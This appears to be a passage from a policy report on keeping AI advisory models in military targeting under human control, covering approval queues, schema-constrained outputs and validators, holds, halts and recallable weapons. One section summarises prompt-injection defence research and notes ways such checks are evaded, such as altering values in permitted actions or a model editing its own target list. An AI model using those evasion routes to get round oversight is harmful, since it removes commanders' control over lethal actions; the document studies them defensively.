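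These changes answer the critics only in part, because an officer with better information can still be wrong or in a hurry. The critics' argument concerns bad advice, but separate credentials also protect against a model that acts without permission, even if the officer is a poor judge of targets. A military that dropped separate credentials because approval is sometimes a formality would lose that protection and gain only a little speed.

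### What the step costs in time

A computer can sign and check an approval in well under a second, so nearly all the delay comes from the person giving it. Neither Wei and Shu nor Braga and colleagues measured approval times, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

Suppose a proper review takes three minutes on average, some reviews take much longer than others, and proposals arrive at random. A standard queueing formula then gives the average time from proposal to decision:

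| Proposals per hour | Approvers | Average time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One | 6 minutes |
| 15 | One | 12 minutes |
| 18 | One | 30 minutes |
| 18 | Two, each taking the next proposal | Just under 4 minutes |

At the busier rates, most of the delay comes from waiting for the officer to become free. If a truck will drive off in ten minutes, a three-minute review can finish in time only if the queue is short. A second officer who can approve proposals independently removes most of the wait. A two-person rule would not, because both officers would have to review every proposal, and the average delay at 18 proposals an hour would still be at least 30 minutes. It makes more sense to reserve that rule for the most dangerous strikes.

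At the rate of about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, a ten-minute review of each would have taken about 57 hours of work a day, or seven officers on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing proposals that were then rejected would have added to that, but it would still have been little staff time for a campaign of that size. Officers could also have reviewed the preplanned targets long before the aircraft took off.

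At the 1,000 decisions an hour the Army hopes to reach, three-minute reviews would keep 50 approvers busy at all times. The directive allows for incoming missiles by exempting some defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises and can stop them.

### Testing whether approval changes anything

Braga and colleagues propose a simulated exercise that would measure, among other things, how long approval takes and how often people override the system. Both measures are useful, but the override rate can mislead. Suppose 100 proposals include five wrong ones, and two officers each refuse ten, giving both an override rate of 10 per cent. The first refuses four of the five wrong proposals and six of the 95 right ones. The second chooses at random and, on average, refuses 0.5 wrong proposals and 9.5 right ones.

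A better test would divide the proposals in an exercise with planted errors into three groups and compare the outcomes. The simulation would carry out every proposal in the first group automatically. In the second, officers would approve or refuse proposals on the model's own screen. In the third, officers would have an independent source, a sample of rejected options and an easy way to refuse. The organisers would count the wrong strikes and the launchers lost in each group. If officers in the second group let through as many wrong strikes as the automatic system, the critics are right about that kind of approval. If officers in the third group do no better, the defenders' remedies have failed too.

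The organisers could also test directly whether the software's ranking determines which option officers choose. They would give different officers the same facts and options but change which option is ranked first, then check whether most officers still pick the top one.

Such an exercise can be small. If ordinary approvers catch 20 per cent of planted errors and better-equipped ones catch 50 per cent, about 40 errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The exercise would need more errors if only a few officers reviewed them all.

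## Limiting a model's output to a fixed set of actions

An officer can sign a strike proposal only if it is specific. Language models normally write prose, and a sentence such as "recommend engaging the vehicle near the junction" doesn't specify which vehicle to engage, what weapon to use or what evidence supports the strike. A designer can make the model fill in a form instead. Ordinary software can then check the completed form, called a typed action, before anyone acts on it.

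### From prose to a typed action

A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the values each field may take, such as a date, a number within a range or one item from a short list.

Developers can ask a model to follow the schema and discard the messages that break it, or they can use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from breaking it. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, after scoring every possible next piece. In constrained decoding, ordinary software rules out the pieces that would break the schema before the model's next piece is chosen. For example, if the schema permits three values in the weapon field, the model can write only one of those three.

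Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a message but not its truth, and it can cause errors. A model that must label every vehicle as a tank, a launcher or a truck will give a bus one of those labels. The schema therefore needs an "unknown" value. Models do use such options, as in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues.

The message then goes to the validator. Some rules, such as a maximum size for the strike area, concern only the message. Others compare the message with records the model can't alter, such as a no-strike list. The validator should reject by default, so that a missing field, an unfamiliar value or a failed database stops the message. If it only blocked messages on a forbidden list, it would let through any that nobody had thought to include.

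Wei and Shu want models to produce "structured outputs, not executable commands". They would also convert every model's output into a common schema before the military's software uses it. A military that lost access to one model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, could then connect another without rewriting its rules.

### Formats that armed forces already use

Militaries have long used messages with fixed formats. An air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions for a day, uses standard lines and fields so that each unit's software can find that unit's missions. A call for fire, an observer's request for artillery, gives the observer's identity, the type of mission, the target's location and description, and how the guns should engage it. Digital versions send these elements as coded fields. Link 16 uses a stricter format, packing most messages into fixed-length strings of bits in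 which a bit's position determines its meaning.

These formats show that forces can fight using a limited set of messages, but they don't separate advice from action. Link 16 can carry both a report of an aircraft's position and an assignment to attack it. A model allowed to use every Link 16 message type could therefore issue attack orders without breaking the format. It should get only the message types it needs for reports and proposals.

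An observer making a call for fire can specify "at my command", which means the gun crews prepare but wait for a separate order to fire. Most message formats like this one also leave room for free text, because no list of fields covers everything, and software can't check that text as it checks the fixed fields.

### A proposal that fails and one that passes

The table shows a simple schema for strikes on vehicles, with two proposals that a model might write. Its values and limits are invented.

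| Field | Rule | Proposal 1: a launcher | Proposal 2: a bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target identifier | Must be on the current target list | T-417 | T-422 |
| Source identifiers | At least two | Satellite image, intercepted signal | Drone video, analyst's report |
| Image date | Less than 30 minutes old | Three days old | Four minutes old |
| Weapon class | Small or medium | Small | Small |
| Area limit | Expected damage stays within 50 metres, with no protected site inside | 50 metres | 50 metres |
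| Result | | Rejected | Passed |

The validator rejects the first proposal because the image is three days old and the launcher has probably moved. It should read the date from the image file, since the model could enter the wrong one. This kind of rule is meant to catch outdated information, such as the record behind the Minab strike, but it fails if someone has put a new date on an old record.

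The second proposal passes every rule, although the target is a bus. The model labelled it a launcher, and an analyst who watched the same video agreed and added it to the target list. Both sources exist, but they contain the same error. A rule requiring a second type of sensor would stop this proposal, but each rule catches only the kind of error that someone foresaw.

Neither proposal can order a strike, because the type has no "release" value. An officer still has to approve the second one, and a screen that marks it "validated" might make her less careful. "Format and dates checked" would be a more accurate label. The schema also needs a separate type for withdrawing a proposal, and the validator must accept a withdrawal even if the target is no longer on the list.

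### Results from agent benchmarks

Computer scientists have developed similar limits to protect AI agents from prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the paper's simplest pattern, the model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. In a more permissive pattern, the model fixes its whole plan before reading anything untrusted. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the boss would commit to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. Text hidden in the calendar could not add a second email, but it could change the contents of the first.

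A fixed plan can stop a false image from making an agent take an unplanned action, but the image can still make the agent propose the wrong building as a target. This gap is serious in a strike chain because the most important contents of a proposal come from sensors that an enemy can try to deceive.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, an agent that writes a complete program from a catalogue of permitted operations before it sees the live website. Baya completed 77.8 per cent of 581 ordinary web tasks, while two agents that chose each step as they went completed 66.7 and 55.1 per cent. In a separate security test, no attack on Baya succeeded, compared with 16.2 and 25.5 per cent of attacks on the other two.

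Fixed actions therefore don't have to make an agent less useful. But the researchers built the catalogue by hand for each website, and its descriptions of what the site could do probably account for part of the gain. Baya was also slow, taking 327 seconds on average, compared with 87 and 60. The researchers did not cover attacks that only change the values inside a permitted action, and the bus problem lies in those values.

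*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that also tries to protect the values. It fixes the plan and then checks whether untrusted data could influence a sensitive action. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for agents, these checks cut the attack success rate to zero. They also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside information. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent needs the account number printed on it. Targeting depends almost entirely on outside information, so a rule against using any data an enemy could influence would reject nearly every proposal.

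*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the validator described here. The software required an action's destination, such as an email recipient, to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. It also required high-risk actions, such as deletions, to match a word in the request. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals (88.9 per cent) and allowed every step of 91 out of 97 legitimate tasks. The harmful goals it missed relied on the content of permitted actions. The researchers replayed recorded actions instead of running a live model, so the results don't show whether an agent would look for another route after a refusal.

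In a second test, on 2,000 invented requests, Ali and colleagues varied how strict the software was:

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' choice | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| Stricter | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| Strictest | 99.9% | 89.9% |

The strictest setting would be little different from switching the agent off. The researchers' chosen setting stopped 78 more harmful requests than basic access control did. One simple rule, which kept each organisation out of the others' data, stopped 53 of those. A rule confining each unit's proposals to its assigned area might be similarly useful to a military.

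Such checks can also reduce how many actions a person has to approve. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents ask for approval only when an action fails a policy check, and they need fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. This would suit minor actions, such as re-aiming a camera. It would be a mistake for strikes, because the proposal to bomb the bus passes every check, so nobody would review it.

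### Messages that cannot turn into orders

Leaving out the release value helps even when the weapon's software already demands an officer's signature. A false alarm in 1980 shows why the form of a message matters too. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The test messages had the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

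On 3 June, a faulty chip began changing some of the zeros in NORAD's outgoing messages to 2s. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. NORAD's staff saw no attack and had no display of what their system was sending. Three days later, while they were trying to reproduce the fault, it caused another alert.

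GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the June failures partly to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD then added programs to compare each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and required its commander to release all warnings. It also changed the test messages to a standard communications format. Checking only the format of messages would not have caught the false warnings, which were valid messages. But a test message with no field for missiles is much harder to turn into a warning by changing a digit. A strike proposal with a status field that could read "proposed" or "released" would have the same flaw as the old test messages, because changing that one field could turn a proposal into a released strike.

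Opinions differ on how dangerous the alarms were. In 1985, GAO told Congress that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater said the country had not been close to nuclear war, because staff judged the data false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a language model's mistakes are often coherent and can be harder to spot than random 2s.

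In a crash or fire, stray electricity can reach a nuclear weapon's circuits. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of the non-nuclear equipment in American nuclear weapons, had to make sure that this electricity could not imitate a real arming signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes a signal made of two kinds of event, A and B, in a set order. A switch in the weapon compares each event with a pattern, typically stored in steel teeth. Each correct event moves the switch forward one step, and a single wrong one locks it in a safe position.

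The pattern has to be unlike anything an accident tends to produce. Consider 23 As followed by one B. If a damaged circuit produced As and Bs at random with equal probability, the chance of getting this pattern would be (1/2)²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. But damage can favour one event. If the circuit produced an A 23 times out of 24, the chance would be

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 1/64

Because the pattern has 12 As and 12 Bs, a constant bias towards either event only makes it less likely than 1 in 17 million. A loose wire swinging between two contacts could still produce equal numbers of each, as in ABABAB, so the designers also balance the pairs of events and avoid other regular patterns.

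*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives the standard for the whole safety design, which is that the chance of a nuclear detonation before launch must be no more than one in a million per accident. Engineers can meet this standard with two independent safety systems that each fail no more than once in a thousand times. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the systems don't share a fault, and the same is true of a model and its checker.

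Under Sandia's rule, no equipment between the control and the weapon may store the pattern, since a fault could then send the whole sequence. For the same reason, an advisory model's software should hold no ready-made release order. But Sandia was guarding against accidents, and its patterns are usually not secret. A language model could copy a pattern it had read in a manual, so a distinctive pattern can't replace the officer's secret key.

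### When the model translates an order

A typed action can also carry a person's order to a machine. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets one person direct a group of drones and robot boats in plain language. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives sample commands from the contest, including one that puts five craft into formation and another that tells them to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

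OpenAI joined a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms through partner companies. Unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted all generative AI limited to translation. But the contest's later phases include finding and engaging targets, and SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced progress on 19 November and will publish the results when the contest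 ends.

A model that translates orders is not advisory. Someone can reject advice because it comes before a decision, but a translated order comes after the decision and may go straight to the drones. Translation also involves choices. The command about Line Bravo doesn't define a threat or specify what the drones should do if one crosses the line. If the permitted actions are "report" and "attack", the model has to choose one or ask for clarification.

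Radio operators catch misheard orders by reading them back. Ordinary software could do the same by turning the typed action into a fixed sentence, such as "Drones 1 to 5 hold; if a vehicle crosses Line Bravo, report", and sending nothing until the operator confirms it. A second language model shouldn't write the sentence, because its paraphrase could hide the first model's error. The read-back takes a few seconds and makes the translation a proposal again, which the operator can reject. A designer could skip it for changes of formation. They could also leave "attack" out of the voice vocabulary, so that every attack needs a signed approval.

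Even when a model translates a command correctly, the operator may delegate more than they realise. Breaking Defense reports that the contest's software must make detailed plans for several vehicles, adapt them to new information and keep working when jamming cuts off the operator. In an apparently related experiment, a lead drone and three others struck three simulated tanks. The Pentagon's narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but the company whose software coordinated the swarm said a human had designated the targets. An "attack" command alone could describe either arrangement, whereas a schema that required the operator to name each target would permit only human designation.

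### The cost in speed and flexibility

The checks take almost no time. In Ali and colleagues' prototype, the full set, including digital signatures, took less than 0.2 milliseconds for 99 per cent of requests, and 160 simple rules took less than 0.01 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time taken by the model and the network, but even a slow database query would be short compared with an officer's three-minute review. The four or more extra minutes that Baya needed would matter if a truck were about to drive off. Much of that time was probably spent writing and testing a new program for each task, which a military could avoid by preparing its schemas in advance.

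The larger drawback is lost flexibility. An analyst may see a launcher parked beside a school and want to wait until the children have gone home. If the schema has no field for a start time, she can drop the proposal or submit a valid one that leaves out the most important fact. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't recover by replanning when the operation it needs is missing from the catalogue. People under pressure may also pick the nearest permitted value, which produces a false record that still fits the schema.

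New targets create a similar problem. Of the six legitimate tasks that Ali and colleagues' software wrongly blocked, five involved an email address that was not yet in the directory. Letting the agent add addresses would have fixed this but given attackers a way around the rule. A validator that accepts only listed targets will likewise reject a newly discovered launcher, and a model that can edit the list can evade the validator. A person therefore has to add the launcher, which could take several of the ten minutes before it leaves.

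Rejecting outputs by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe, but doing nothing is dangerous when a missile is incoming. Missile defence therefore needs its own small schema, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a general one.

For slower decisions, the schema can include an "other" value that sends an unusual case to a person, and a remarks field that people read but no software acts on. Commanders would need to track how often staff use each. If a third of proposals depend on the remarks, the schema is missing something that matters, and the validator is checking the less important part of the message.

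## Delays and recallable actions

The proposal to bomb the bus passes every check that software can complete in a fraction of a second, but evidence that might expose the mistake takes longer to arrive. A hold delays the strike to allow time for that evidence. A recallable strike can begin sooner and still leave time to stop it.

### When a hold is affordable

In a hypothetical cruise missile strike, staff spend 60 minutes on analysis and 10 on approval, and the missile flies for 50, for a total of 120 minutes. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the total falls to 61. The analysis is 60 times as fast, but the whole process is only about twice as fast because AI doesn't shorten the missile's flight. Adding a five-minute hold would use five of the 59 minutes saved and bring the total to 66, which is still 1.8 times as fast as without AI.

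The same five-minute hold matters much more in a short chain. If an armed drone is already overhead, the steps might take one minute for analysis, three for approval and one for the missile. The hold doubles the total to ten minutes, and a truck that leaves after nine escapes. A ship's crew that first sees an incoming missile 45 seconds before impact has no time for a hold long enough for a person to use, although software could still compare two radars in half a second.

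How much a hold costs depends on how long targets stay put. If a type of target stays for an average of *τ* minutes and is equally likely to leave at any moment, a hold of *h* minutes loses this share of the real targets that the force would otherwise have hit:

*m* = 1 − e^(−*h*/*τ*)

This is *m* in the earlier test of whether a pause prevents more harm than it causes. The table applies that test to a five-minute hold, assuming that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and that the hold catches 40 per cent of those.

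| Average stay | Real targets lost to the hold | Harm of a wrong strike needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 39% | 19 times the value of a correct strike |
| One hour | 8% | About 4 times |
| One day | 0.3% | About one-sixth |

The hold is worthwhile for targets that stay in place for a day, on almost any view of how bad a wrong strike is. For targets that stay ten minutes, it is worthwhile only if the commander would let 19 launchers escape to spare one bus. If the hold catches only one wrong recommendation in ten, every figure in the last column becomes four times larger.

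The delay can also begin at different points. Under one version of the rule, nobody may release a weapon until five minutes after the recommendation, however they spend that time. An approval that takes ten minutes already satisfies this rule, so the hold only delays strikes approved in under five minutes. This kind of hold adds the least delay and stops the hastiest approvals, but it gives careful officers no extra time for new evidence to reach them.

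### Delay is different from throughput

A hold makes each strike later without reducing the number a force can carry out in a day. Take 1,000 proposals a day, roughly the number of targets that CSIS reports for the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If they arrive evenly and each waits 30 minutes, the number waiting at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the wait:

(1,000 ÷ 24) × 0.5 ≈ 21

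Once the first half-hour has passed, proposals leave the queue as fast as they enter it, and the force still handles 1,000 a day.

Holding each proposal for half an hour takes little staff time, but the human review that makes the hold useful can take a lot. If an officer spends the full half-hour examining each of 1,000 daily proposals, the work takes 500 staff hours a day, or 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. A cell with only 40 officers would finish 640 proposals a day, and its backlog would grow by 360 every day.

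As a compromise, software could use the hold to request another drone pass or satellite image for each target, and people could examine only the proposals where the new image conflicts with the old one. If that were one proposal in ten, the checking would take 50 staff hours a day. Nobody would examine the bus if it looked like a launcher in both images.

Waiting also makes the evidence older. The validator described earlier rejects any image that is 30 minutes old, so after a half-hour hold every proposal would fail the check unless a new image came in. The validator should run again when the hold ends.

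In practice, proposals come in bursts. If 200 arrive in an hour, about 100 will be waiting at once, and a commander who sees 100 targets in a queue may be tempted to release them in bulk.

### Fixed, graduated and batched holds

A fixed hold is the simplest design, and stock exchanges have tried very short ones. Investors Exchange (IEX), a small American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, about a third of a thousandth of a second. It does this by sending messages along a 61-kilometre path, according to WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq*. The delay protects slower traders from the fastest ones, who could otherwise see a share's price move on another exchange and buy at IEX's old price before it changed. IEX exempts some price updates from the delay, so its computers can correct old prices while the fast traders' orders are still on their way.

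Exempting cancellations from a delay seems to matter a great deal. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) reviews a laboratory experiment in which participants could pay for faster trading technology. Spending on speed did not change when an exchange delayed everything equally, but it fell by 20 per cent when the exchange exempted cancellations by the traders offering prices. A strike chain could use a similar exemption by delaying orders to fire but never cancellations.

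Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, studied IEX as it introduced exchange trading, and with it the delay, one group of shares at a time. Trading costs fell on average, but the evidence on how well prices reflected new information was mixed. Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that delays help the exchange that adopts them, but that their effect on the whole market is unclear, partly because IEX handles only about 2 per cent of trading. They also describe a European exchange, Aquis, that banned some fast traders from accepting others' offers, which amounts to an infinite delay. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank by 11 per cent, but Aquis later dropped the ban because its clients wanted more trades and faster ones.

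This evidence suggests that a very short hold can work if machines use the time well, and that users may push to remove a delay even when it has measurable benefits. It cannot establish how long a military should wait.

A graduated hold lengthens with the stakes. A strike on a lone vehicle in a desert might wait two minutes and a strike on one beside houses ten, while a strike that could widen the war might wait until a more senior officer reviews it. If the evidence is old, the hold can last until a new image arrives. The advisory model must not set the length, because if it missed the houses, it would also set too short a hold. Ordinary software could set the length from a map and the date of the image. Staff might still learn which descriptions lead to short holds and start to favour them.

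In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) object to rules that prescribe a method. They propose that states agree on a result for AI in nuclear command, such as a chance of accidental launch below one in 10 million a year, and then choose their own safeguards. They borrow an example from America's nuclear regulator, in which a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. By the same logic, a military would cap the rate of wrong strikes and let a unit with a good second sensor shorten its wait before striking. This is a better rule than a fixed delay if the unit knows its rate of wrong strikes. Many units won't, and anyone can check whether a unit waited ten minutes.

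Batching collects proposals and releases them together for review. Some economists want stock exchanges to batch orders so that being a microsecond faster than a rival no longer matters. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite an estimate that eliminating this race for speed would lower one measure of trading costs by 17 per cent. Some European exchanges run batch auctions, but these have attracted little business.

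A targeting cell that received 1,000 proposals a day and reviewed them every 15 minutes would see about ten at a time, after an average wait of seven and a half minutes. The main benefit would be that officers could compare proposals. An officer who sees six supposed launchers along the same road in one batch may realise that she is looking at a bus route. She might miss this if the six came up separately, with other targets in between. The drawback is that the wait depends on chance, and a truck found just after one batch closes has to wait the full 15 minutes for the next. Planned air sorties already go through in daily batches, so batching would mainly affect targets that appear during operations, which are also the most likely to leave.

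### Halts triggered by an unusual tempo

An automatic halt causes no delay on an ordinary day, because software measures the pace of events and stops the process only when the pace jumps. In the treaty that CERL proposes, the measure might include growth in the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon, and surveillance would continue during the pause so that commanders could see what was happening. A single force could also use a simpler version. If a cell that normally gets 40 proposals an hour suddenly gets 200, the software could stop passing them on.

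A jump in the number of proposals might mean that a model has started labelling buses as launchers. It might also mean that the enemy has attacked, in which case a halt would come at the worst possible time. The count alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

Such halts proved awkward in American stock markets on 24 August 2015. After the flash crash of 2010, exchanges had adopted a rule that stops trading in a single security when its price moves too far. As Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, software sets a band around the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes.

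The rule had worked well for single shares, but no market-wide shock had tested it. That morning, prices fell sharply at the opening after a sell-off in Asia. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange, count 1,278 halts, compared with 39 on a typical day. Most of the halts were in funds that trade like shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) gives the regulator's count of 1,058 halts in 327 of these funds, and reports that 80 per cent of all such funds had no halts.

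Many securities reopened and then halted again. Wilson and colleagues counted 79 that halted five or more times, for a total of 552 halts. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade association, ICI, reports that some halts came within a minute of reopening.

More than 60 per cent of the halts happened while prices were rising. For the most heavily traded securities, the band allowed moves of 10 per cent during the first 15 minutes of the day and 5 per cent after that. A fund could therefore fall a long way while the 10 per cent limit applied, then hit the 5 per cent limit repeatedly as it recovered. Funds also kept trading while some of the shares they held were halted, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and some traders stopped trading. Automated trading systems probably made this worse, because they were built to shut down when prices looked like data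 errors.

Wilson and colleagues think the halts probably calmed prices to some degree but slowed the recovery. Nobody can rerun the morning without the halts to check whether they did more harm than good. The New York Stock Exchange also had an interest in the answer, since its sister exchange listed most of the halted funds. But the repeated halts are good evidence that five minutes was often too short to fix whatever had caused the first one.

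One market participant told the exchange that traders needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt", meaning one that ends when enough buyers and sellers are ready. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, largely took this approach in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017). A pause now normally lasts until the security's main exchange reopens trading through a set procedure, even if that takes more than ten minutes. The equivalent for a targeting cell would be to resume when someone has explained the surge, instead of when a timer runs out.

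Halts also tend to happen at the same time. Gerig and Murphy found that funds whose prices moved most closely with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 21 times more likely to have their trading paused than those that moved least closely with it. A large enemy attack would likewise trigger halts in many units at once. A force would have to exempt its defences in advance and let a commander lift the other halts quickly.

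People may also change their behaviour when they see a halt coming. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model a halt in all market trading after a large fall in prices. In their model, investors rush to sell as prices approach the trigger, before the halt locks them in, which makes the halt more likely. Data on American share futures fit the model. China introduced a halt at a 5 per cent fall in January 2016. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

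A targeting cell that saw it was nearing a limit of 200 strikes might similarly hurry doubtful ones through. The trigger should therefore be something that staff can't rush to beat. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt tied to volatility has milder side effects than one tied to the price level. Hui Chen, the MIT economist who led the other study, told Vereckey that regulators should look for more direct evidence that a market has stopped working. In a strike chain, that might be a rise in the share of proposals that a second sensor contradicts. That share should stay low in a real attack, when the sensors agree, and rise when a model misidentifies buses as launchers. The measure would fail against an enemy who used decoys to make the sensors disagree.

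### Launching first and deciding later

In the 1950s, US Air Force bombers might have had only minutes to take off before Soviet weapons destroyed them, but the warning might have been false. A hold could not solve this problem. Strategic Air Command (SAC) aimed to keep a third of its aircraft on the ground with weapons loaded and crews ready, according to a history from Air Force Global Strike Command. Those aircraft still needed an order to take off.

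In 1958, the Air Force's chief of staff described a way round this in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. On warning of an attack, crews would take off and fly towards their targets, but turn back at a set point unless they had received a "go" word. He had ordered SAC to launch its alert force this way automatically in a defence emergency. The procedure, at first called "Fail Safe", became known as positive control.

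Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gave the public version that year. Unidentified shapes on radar were enough to send the crews up. A crew ordered to continue had to cross-check the message and its radio frequency, then get a further order confirming it. Headquarters could still recall an aircraft at any time before it dropped its bombs. Time reported that no aircraft sent up because of an unexplained radar signal had ever reached its turn-back point.

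The most important choice in this design is whether crews continue or turn back if they hear nothing. In the Air Force's tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. The table compares positive control with a design in which crews continue unless they hear a recall, assuming 100 bombers and a radio message that reaches 95 of them.

| What a crew does if it hears nothing | After a false alarm | After a real attack |
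|---|---|---|
| Turns back | No bombers attack | 95 attack |
| Continues | 5 attack | 100 attack |

Strategic Air Command accepted having five fewer bombers in a real war to avoid five bombers starting a war by mistake. The balance might be different for a missile aimed at a bunker, but every designer of a recallable weapon has to decide what the weapon does when its communication link fails.

The chief of staff wrote that a launch on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". A bomber crash near Thule ten years later showed that he was wrong about accidents. That bomber was on airborne alert, a more demanding practice that kept some bombers in the air at all times. SAC tested airborne alert from a base in Maine between September and December 1958. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages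 that needed no answer. A crew that stopped hearing them would have had reason to suspect that its radio link had failed.

He also left out the Soviet Union's reaction. The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, complained at the UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) that American bombers flying towards Soviet borders could set off an atomic war. The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, answered that the Soviet Union wanted the bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks". Both had a point. The Council voted nine to one against the Soviet proposal to stop the flights. The Soviet Union vetoed an American plan for international inspection in the Arctic, which might have helped each side tell an alert from an attack.

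President Eisenhower had a similar worry about American flights over Soviet territory. His advisers had told him he would have to retaliate if Soviet aircraft seemed to be heading for the United States, and he thought the Soviets might reason the same way, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. People watching a bomber on radar don't know, as its crew does, that it will turn back unless it receives further orders.

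### Weapons that can be called off

Some modern weapons allow a similar delay after launch. Recent versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile carry a two-way satellite link that lets operators redirect the missile to a different target in flight or have it circle. At a Tomahawk's speed of about 880 kilometres an hour, the 50-minute flight in the invented chain covers about 730 kilometres. If staff can redirect the missile until two minutes before impact, they have 48 minutes to keep checking the target, and the whole chain still takes 61 minutes. The five-minute hold gave them much less time and delayed the strike.

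A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles until its operator picks a target. On some types, the operator watches through the drone's camera and can call off the strike seconds before impact, for example if a child walks into view. The camera shows the target from much closer than the image the model used to propose it, and the model may never have seen this view, so the operator's check is more independent than most. Many of these drones can't land safely, so after calling off a strike the operator needs another target or an empty place to crash the drone. That could tempt the operator to accept a poor second target.

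Nobody can recall an intercontinental ballistic missile after launch, so any delay has to come before it. Test missiles carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them in flight, but the United States has not fitted one to missiles on alert, partly because an enemy might learn to trigger it.

Recalling a missile requires a communications link that works wherever the missile is. An enemy will try to jam the link, most likely near the target, where operators have their last chance to stop the strike. If the missile is designed to ditch itself when it loses the link, a jammer protects every target it covers, but if the missile continues, operators can't correct a mistake. A military could choose what the missile does for each strike, letting it continue towards an isolated bunker but making it ditch if there is a school near the target.

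The weapon also has to verify that a recall is genuine. An enemy who could forge recalls could turn away every missile, so a recall needs a digital signature, just as an approval does. But recalls and approvals don't need the same signers. A force could require one particular officer to approve a strike and allow any of a dozen people to call it off, unless troops under fire are waiting for the strike.

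Being able to recall a missile may also make people more willing to launch it, which is one way Sagan thought a safeguard could backfire. Suppose staff notice 60 per cent of mistakes during the flight and the recall link works 90 per cent of the time. Recall then stops 54 per cent of wrong strikes. If five of every 100 missiles were previously aimed at the wrong target, recall would reduce the number of wrong strikes to about 2.3. But if commanders take less care because they can recall a missile, and ten of every 100 are now aimed at the wrong target, there would be 4.6 wrong strikes, almost as many as without recall. A force could guard against this by requiring the same evidence for a recallable launch as for any other.

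### Fast defences and slow attacks

Another way to get more time is to make waiting less dangerous. If a force can shoot down the first missiles, or survive them and still fight, its leaders don't have to decide within minutes whether to attack. The force can then keep a fast link between sensors and defensive weapons, and build delays into the use of all other weapons.

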